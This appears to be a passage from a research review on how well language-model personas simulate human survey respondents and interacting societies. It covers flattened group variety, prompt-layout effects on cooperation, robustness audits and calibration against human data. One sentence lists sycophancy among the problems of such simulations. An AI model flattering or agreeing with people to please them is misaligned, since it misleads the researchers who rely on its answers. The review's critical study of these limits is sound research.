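The agents also wrote what they would do about a restaurant with conflicting reviews and a medicine criticised on social media. In every run, between 8 and 11 of 15 coded behaviours were at least 20 percentage points more common among the agents than among people. Agents were much more likely to consult regulators, express worry and appeal to fairness or loyalty. Personas with a higher reflection level consulted regulators more often in all seven runs, as more reflective people do, so the assignment had some effect, but the baseline rate was far too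 high. Reflection is not a value, but if nearly every agent behaves like a conscientious assistant, this could hide differences in values in the same way.

### Flattened groups

Models can also make the members of a group too similar. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared answers from 3,200 people in the United States with those of four models from 2023, including GPT-4. The models answered as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. The models' answers varied less than people's on all the questions and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three. The researchers attribute this lack of variety to training, which rewards a model for producing the most likely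 text.

They also asked people outside each group to imitate its members. For some groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were mostly closer to the imitations than to what members said about themselves. When GPT-4 played someone with impaired vision, it linked its view of immigration to not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. Models may learn such answers from text that names an identity, which is often written about the group rather than by its members.

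More recent models still lose variety, even when the persona includes the individual's values. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used personas from 12 countries that stated the respondent's position on the two World Values Survey axes. The measure of variety was

dispersion retention = standard deviation of the model's answers ÷ standard deviation of people's answers

GPT-4o scored 0.58, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.65. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's. The first stage of instruction training reduced its score to 0.59 and made the model only 0.9 points more accurate at predicting individual answers.

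Some loss of dispersion is unavoidable when a model gives its best guess for each person. If a persona accounts for half the variance in real answers, perfect guesses would have a dispersion of √0.5, or about 0.71. A well-calibrated model could restore the lost dispersion by sampling its answers at temperature 1. But when Ziaei did this with two models trained on survey answers, dispersion rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 in one and from 0.62 to 0.65 in the other, because both models were overconfident.

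*When Synthetic Users Fail* disputes that models flatten groups, because it found that models exaggerate the differences between groups. A model can do both. Suppose conservatives average 3.2 on a five-point question and liberals 2.8, with every answer common in both groups. A model that gives every conservative a 4 and every liberal a 2 has removed all variety within the groups and widened the gap between them from 0.4 points to 2.

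### What each repair improves

Researchers have tried several ways to make simulated individuals more realistic, and most improve one kind of accuracy without improving the others.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, divided each decision into three steps. The model first turns a profile into traits without seeing the task, then infers how someone with those traits would experience the situation, and finally chooses based on that experience. With all four models tested, this method matched the overall results of two sets of human experiments better than ordinary personas did. The researchers did not try to reproduce individuals, and their method was the best at matching the spread of people's answers with only one of the four models.

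| Change | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Removing biographies (Atif and colleagues) | Faithfulness of GPT-4o and Gemini | Drift; moderate profiles still shrank with Gemini and Gemma |
| Expert-written profiles (Wang, Ren and colleagues) | Fit with the profile in debate | Spread of the population not tested |
| Training on survey answers (Ziaei) | Accuracy of Tulu 3 70B, from 49.7% to 57.9% | Dispersion fell from 0.64 to 0.50, and was 0.11 for Nigeria |
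| Mixing in answers from an unaligned model (Ziaei) | Dispersion, from 0.51 to 0.62 | Dispersion for Nigeria still only 0.36 |
| Names instead of group labels (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson) | Similarity to Black participants' own answers | Less benefit for white participants |
| Three-step decisions (Deng and colleagues) | Match with overall experimental results | Individuals not tested |

Accuracy alone is a poor target when training models on survey answers, because rewarding correct predictions can push a model towards the typical answer. In Ziaei's test, always giving the most common answer to a question would be right 52.6 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4o, but would produce no variety in the answers to that question.

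Giving agents a person's answers to other survey questions may preserve variety better. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, agents with such answers were more diverse on all four scales than agents with only demographic details. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) instead adjusts the model's parameters for each combination of demographic traits. This method came closer than several others to the real spread of answers on two survey questions, one about competition and one about satisfaction with the political system.

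Researchers who only need realistic survey data may not need a language model. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates data with specified correlations, matched the best simulated respondents. But a copula cannot simulate conversations, so it cannot replace a language model in studies of how people influence one another.

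## What this means for conclusions drawn from social models

Researchers try to learn about real people by giving surveys or experiments to simulated respondents, or by letting simulated agents interact and watching what the group does. Unstable values damage some of these uses more than others, because some errors cancel out and others accumulate.

### What the simulations are for

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individuals, called agents, that interact. Researchers use it to study how individual behaviour produces group patterns. In a well-known model of segregation, households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Sharply divided neighbourhoods can result even if every household would accept a mixed one. The researcher wrote the rule for moving, so anyone can change it and see the effect.

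A language model lets researchers describe an agent in ordinary words instead of writing rules. Agents can then argue, remember and change their plans, but the researchers have not specified how an agent that values Tradition will respond to a new neighbour. The model determines that response, and may determine it differently when the prompt changes.

In a simulated survey sample, or silicon sample, a researcher gives a model hundreds or thousands of personas and asks each the same questions. The personas don't interact with each other. Researchers call a persona a digital twin if it is based on one real person's interview or earlier answers. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) list attractions including low cost, respondents who don't tire of long questionnaires, and access to groups that are hard to recruit or no longer alive.

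### The argument against them

The argument for doubting these simulations is that we can learn about people from them only if the differences between agents come from the attributes the researcher assigned. But the values agents express also depend on the model's defaults and on irrelevant features of the context, so the results may describe the model instead of the people.

The second premise is well supported. In the investment experiment with coloured brochures, for example, swapping the colours changed the estimated effect of a persona's attitude to risk by 25.5 percentage points.

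The first premise needs correcting in two ways. It leaves out that assigned attributes must also have realistic effects. A model that makes every conservative oppose a policy bases its answers on an assigned attribute, but still misrepresents conservatives. The premise is also too strict for experiments, which compare the same kinds of agents under two conditions:

simulated effect = real effect + (error with treatment − error without treatment)

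Suppose a model overstates everyone's donations by one point. If a charity appeal raises real donations from 3 to 4 points, the model's figures are 4 and 5, and the simulated effect is still correct. But if the appeal mentions children and this makes the model overstate donations by two points, its figures are 4 and 6, and the simulated effect is 2 points instead of 1.

So the argument is weaker against simulations in which the errors cancel in the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

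### Exploring hypotheses

A researcher looking for ideas can tolerate some bad ones, because a later study with people can reject them. For this reason, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that simulations are already useful for pilot studies, if researchers are cautious. They also list five problems to solve before wider use: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, sycophancy, human-like results from processes unlike human ones, and poor generalisation to new situations.

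Even a pilot study has to separate good ideas from bad ones better than chance. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues on 156 published studies in psychology and management. Models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none.

Suppose a charity has 100 possible messages, of which 10 work. At those rates, a simulation would approve about 8 of the 10 good messages and 75 of the 90 useless ones. About a tenth of the approved messages would work, which is no better than picking at random. This calculation is pessimistic, because both rates are the highest found and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect real effects. Statistical significance is also a poor filter for simulated results, because a researcher can cheaply add respondents until even a tiny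 difference is significant.

Using a model to predict whether an effect is positive or negative may work better, at least for large effects. Hullman and colleagues report that Manning and colleagues' model got the direction right for 10 of 12 causal links in four simulated social situations, such as bargaining over a mug. The two it got wrong were among the smaller effects.

The argument is weakest against this use, since a false lead leads only to a wasted study. But researchers can also reject a good idea because of a simulation, and then nobody runs the study that would have revealed the mistake.

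### Average treatment effects

The most favourable evidence for simulation concerns average treatment effects, the differences that experimental conditions make to people's average response. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative US samples, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 answer as different Americans under each condition and calculated the predicted effects from its answers. These correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

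Anthis and colleagues describe this result as GPT-4 predicting 91 percent of the variation in the effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. But 0.91 appears to be the adjusted correlation, which has to be squared to give the share of variation. That share would be 83 percent with the adjustment and 72 percent without it.

Predicted effects can correlate strongly with real effects but be the wrong size. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the version of the study published in *Nature*, notes that GPT-4's estimates were around twice as large as the real effects. Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so the model can rank treatments well while exaggerating all of their effects. The number of participants a study needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so researchers who relied on a doubled estimate would recruit only a quarter of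 the people they needed.

GPT-4's training data might also have included the experiments' results. That can't explain most of its success, because the correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public before its training data ended. Few other studies include such a check. Hullman and colleagues report that a review of 53 comparisons between models and people found only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, that used new scenarios.

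The success may not extend to every population or topic. All 70 experiments were surveys of Americans. Cui and colleagues' replication rate fell from 77 to 42 percent on sensitive topics such as race and gender. Assistant training may affect a model's answers most on these topics.

GPT-4 could have predicted the effects without simulating anyone realistically. If it has learned which kinds of message usually persuade Americans, it can correctly predict the difference between two conditions even if no persona resembles a real person. Anthis and colleagues suggest asking a model to predict results as an expert would, instead of playing a persona. A good record of predictions can therefore justify this use even when the first premise fails, but only for experiments similar to those in the record. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using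 either alone, which is a good reason to keep the human forecasters.

### The spread of answers within a population

Many questions about values concern disagreement, such as how many people put Security above Self-Direction. A model's tendency to repeat the same answer directly causes errors on these questions.

Anthis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 points. Each player gets the amount they request, plus 20 points if it is exactly one less than the other player's request. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but in tests by Gao and colleagues, models nearly always chose 19 or 20. Anthis and colleagues attribute this uniformity to both stages of training.

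Efforts to make an assistant fair can make its simulations less accurate. A model that assumes half of chief executives are women would misrepresent the largest American companies, where about 90 percent of chief executives are men.

Recent attempts to replace opinion polls with simulated respondents have had the same problems as earlier studies, in which models made groups too uniform and too different from one another. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of a Pew Research Center report, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

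Adding more agents does little to make a simulated poll more accurate. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns raised the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, and the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Ten times as many respondents should cut random sampling error by about two-thirds, so nearly all of this error must be shared by the agents. Their system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A model can do well on a frequently polled question by reproducing poll results from its training data.

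Simulating individuals can even be less accurate than asking a model for the overall result. Researchers at the survey platform Prolific compared simulated answers with those of 996 Americans, and found that simulating individuals from demographic details tripled the error in the distribution of answers, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Prolific and Verasight, the survey firm that published the work by Morris and colleagues, both have a commercial interest in human respondents, but their results agree with academic work on flattened groups.

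A narrow spread also distorts results that seem to be about averages. Researchers often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a message raises people's support by 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 1, so the standardised effect is 0.2. If a model gets the difference right but has a standard deviation of 0.6, the standardised effect becomes 0.33. GPT-4o's answers had about 60% of the human spread when it answered as people from 12 countries.

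The argument therefore succeeds against using current simulated samples to measure how much people disagree. The spread in those samples depends too much on the model's default and on the stereotypes it associates with a persona.

### Predicting individuals

A digital twin has to reproduce one person's answers, and a demographic description is rarely enough for that. Park and colleagues therefore interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put the transcripts in the prompt, as Anthis and colleagues describe. The resulting agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. Park and colleagues reported an accuracy of 85 percent, but this is not the share of answers that the agents got right. It is a ratio:

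normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent matches ÷ share of answers the person repeats two weeks later

If people repeat 80 percent of their own answers, an agent that matches 68 percent scores 0.85 (68/80). This adjustment is reasonable because an agent shouldn't lose credit for missing answers that the person would not give again.

But the ratio of an agent's accuracy to people's own consistency can be high even when the agent has no information about the individual. Suppose 70 percent of people give the same answer to a question and people repeat their answers 80 percent of the time. An agent that always gives the majority answer would score 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or 0.875. Researchers therefore need to compare a digital twin with such simple guesses and check its accuracy separately for people who hold minority views.

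Richer personas should weaken the argument, since an interview leaves less for the model's defaults to fill in. Anthis and colleagues report that the interviews also reduced the largest gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. But in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a new study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they represented.

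Part of the difficulty is that many people lack a coherent set of political views, as Hullman and colleagues point out, so knowing one of a person's opinions may not help much in predicting another. Some answers also depend on the respondent's mood, and a better model can't predict those.

Accurate individual predictions can also lead to wrong conclusions about groups. Suppose a model predicts donations two dollars too high for Democrats and two dollars too low for Republicans. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the parties is wrong by four dollars. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly. In a regression using those labels, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

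### Patterns that emerge from interaction

In an agent-based model, one agent's answer becomes part of another's context, so an error that would affect only one answer in a survey can change everything that follows.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agents played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each condition 30 times.

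Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers changed only whether the description was laid out as a paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The same change made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

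The layout may matter so much because a strategic player has reasons both to cooperate and to defect, and the persona description does not specify which to choose. Defecting gains more in any single round, but two players who keep cooperating earn three times as much as two who keep defecting. A researcher who used only the paragraph might therefore conclude that self-interested people learn to cooperate, when using the list might have led to the opposite conclusion.

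In an October 2026 follow-up, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, examined how interaction changes the effect of layout. GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2 percent with the paragraph to 23.0 percent with the list. They then had the agents play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, and calculated

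effect of interaction = difference between layouts against another agent − average difference against the fixed strategies

| Model | Largest difference between any two layouts, in points | Effect of interaction (paragraph and list), in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | +48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | +28.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | −8.8 |

For GPT-5.2, the layout made an average difference of 27.1 points against the fixed strategies and 75.2 points against another agent. This makes sense if each defection provokes more defections. But some of the increase may have a simpler cause: an agent has little reason to cooperate with an opponent that always defects under either layout, which leaves less room for a difference against the fixed strategies.

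Errors do not always grow when agents interact, and with DeepSeek they did not. Some details of the setup also matter little. For example, changing how the agents saw the history of the game significantly changed cooperation only for GPT-5.2, by about 6 points.

Both papers also simulate a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation post and reply to one another. In the follow-up, when GPT-5.2's personas were written as prose instead of bullet points, agents chose the same type of action 99.7 percent of the time but the same target only 55.1 percent of the time. With prose, they engaged more with the other side, and the correlation between the opinions of interacting agents fell by 0.194. In the May experiment, starting with a more like-minded network raised that correlation by at most 0.145. If the two experiments are comparable, the format of the personas affected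 the correlation more than who was connected to whom. For Claude and DeepSeek, however, the change in format had no significant effect on it.

The two papers report conflicting effects for some other choices. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. The October results were the reverse. The researchers may have changed other details between the experiments, and if that explains the conflict, it shows how easily such findings can depend on those details.

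Larooij and Törnberg, whose review Ye and colleagues cite, call validation the central challenge for this kind of simulation. They argue that language models may make agents more realistic while adding new uncertainty from opaque behaviour, cultural bias, chance and prompt sensitivity. A realistic outcome is weak evidence by itself that a simulation is valid, because many processes can produce the same outcome. For example, two runs might both end with two hostile camps, even though the members of each camp and their reasons for joining differed between runs.

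The argument therefore applies most strongly to emergent patterns. Agents may lack their assigned values from the start or lose them during the simulation, and the researcher usually has no comparable human society to check the results against.

### Which stability test each use needs

A model does not need every kind of stability for every use.

| Use | What should stay stable | Human evidence still needed |
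|---|---|---|
| Exploring hypotheses | The suggested effect, across several wordings, runs and models | A later study with people |
| Average treatment effects | The difference between conditions, when wording, option order and irrelevant details change | Results of similar experiments |
| Spread within a population | Value faithfulness and the spread of answers, including for moderate and neutral personas | The distribution of answers within each group |
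| Individual prediction | Rank-order and ipsative stability across conversations | The same person's answers on two occasions |
| Emergent patterns | Faithfulness at the start, little drift throughout, and the group result under different layouts | Outcomes in real groups |

Predicting individuals depends more than any other use on the kinds of stability that are usually measured. A twin needs rank-order stability to stay more traditional than another twin, and ipsative stability to keep its own priorities. Estimating an average treatment effect requires neither. Personas can change places in the ranking between conversations without affecting the average, as long as the treatment does not cause the changes.

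High rank-order stability is also not enough for studying the spread of values, because agents can stay in the same order while the differences between them shrink. Researchers studying emergent patterns need to measure values during the simulation, because a questionnaire at the start can't detect what happens after fifty messages. It is better to question copies of the agents, so that the questions don't affect the conversation.

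### Robustness audits

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers check how much a result depends on their choices before drawing conclusions from it. Their framework, TRAILS, separates representation choices, which change how the prompt presents the same simulation (such as the layout of a persona or the order of the instructions), from design choices, which change the simulation itself (such as the model, the memory or the network).

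The audit has five steps. Researchers state their claim, decide which choices are relevant to it, and fix in advance which changes they will test and what would count as the claim still holding. They then report the results and limit the claim accordingly. For example, if echo chambers form only in networks that start out like-minded, the claim applies only to those networks. Researchers learn little about cooperation if it disappears when a paragraph is reformatted as a list, because the result then depends on the implementation.

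Ye and colleagues ask for more evidence as claims become more ambitious. An exploratory result should hold across more than one prompt, run and model. A claim about why a pattern arises also needs checks on memory, interaction and measurement, and policy advice needs the most thorough audit.

The obvious objection to such testing is the number of runs it requires. The Prisoner's Dilemma study had three persona layouts, three descriptions of the game, four forms of memory and four models, so testing every combination 30 times would take 4,320 games. The researchers instead changed one feature at a time, and they recommend concentrating on the features most closely related to the claim. This takes fewer games but can miss interactions between features. For example, they tested memory only with the paragraph persona, and it might matter more with the bullet list.

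An audit can also miss problems in models that nobody tested. Someone who had checked only DeepSeek would have found the layout of the persona almost harmless.

A perfect score on robustness tests would not show that a simulation is accurate. A model that ignored every persona and always gave its default answer would easily pass tests that vary wording and layout. Researchers need human data to show that a result is true of people, although an audit can be enough to show that it is an artefact.

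Researchers can misuse the same flexibility to make a simulation look accurate. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* reports psychologist Jamie Cummins's finding that a few analytic decisions can greatly change how well a silicon sample matches human data. If a team tries 50 prompts and reports the best match, some of that match is luck. Hullman and colleagues explain that Manning and Horton avoid this by choosing prompts on one set of scenarios and measuring accuracy on another. If the researchers draw both sets at random from a defined collection of scenarios, the measured accuracy should hold for the rest of that collection.

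### Reporting variance and limiting claims to groups

An easier precaution is to report how much results vary between runs, wordings and models. Suppose a simulation finds that 60 percent of agents support a policy, with a range of 58 to 62 percent over repeated runs and 35 to 80 percent over reasonable wordings. The first range makes the result look precise, but the second shows that we can't tell from the simulation whether most people support the policy. Even the wider range may be too narrow, because all the wordings can share the same bias.

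Another precaution is to make claims only about collective patterns, not individual agents. This works if the agents' errors are independent, because agents that are too traditional then offset those that are not traditional enough. But averaging doesn't remove errors that have a common cause. For example, the 5,000 simulated poll respondents were almost as wrong as the 500, and the layout of a persona changed the collective level of cooperation by 75 points.

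### Calibration against human data

Statistical calibration is more reliable because it uses real people to measure the model's error. Researchers ask a sample of people, have the model predict the answers of the same people, and also have it predict the answers of many others. One method, prediction-powered inference, combines the three averages:

calibrated average = human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for the others)

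Suppose 200 people rate their support for a policy at 3.4 out of 5 on average. The model predicts 4.0 for these people and 3.9 for 10,000 others from the same population. With λ at 1, the calibrated average is 3.4 − (4.0 − 3.9), or 3.3. The model is 0.6 points too positive about the people in the sample, but this bias appears in both model averages and cancels. The remaining difference of 0.1 suggests that the 200 people may be slightly more supportive than the population as a whole.

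λ controls how much weight that hint gets. Researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible, and the better the model predicts individual answers, the higher it is. If the predictions are useless, λ is close to 0 and the result is just the human average. A bad model therefore does little harm, and its values need not be stable or realistic.

A mediocre model also does little good. For an average, with the best λ, the number of human responses that would give equal precision is

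effective sample = n ÷ (1 − r² × N ÷ (N + n))

Here n is the number of people, N is the number of additional predictions, and r is the correlation between predictions and real answers. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The effective sample rose to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 in the formula. Doubling the effective sample would require a correlation of at least 0.71, however many predictions the researchers added.

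The method assumes that the people in the sample and the simulated people come from the same population, or that the researchers know how to reweight them. It also assumes that the model was not trained on the sample's answers and that the sample is large enough to estimate the error reliably. As Hullman and colleagues point out, a sample that large may be enough to answer the question without a model. Calibration is most useful when human responses are expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in some health research. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers choose a calibration method and divide a budget between people and predictions.

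Calibration cannot support the most ambitious uses of social models. It cannot correct for errors about a population that nobody can survey, such as people in the past, because there are no human answers from which to estimate the error. It also assumes that responses are independent, and this assumption fails when agents influence one another. To calibrate a simulated society, researchers would have to treat each whole group as one observation and compare simulated groups with many real ones. If they studied thirty villages, for example, they would have thirty observations instead of thousands, which is very little data for estimating the model's error.
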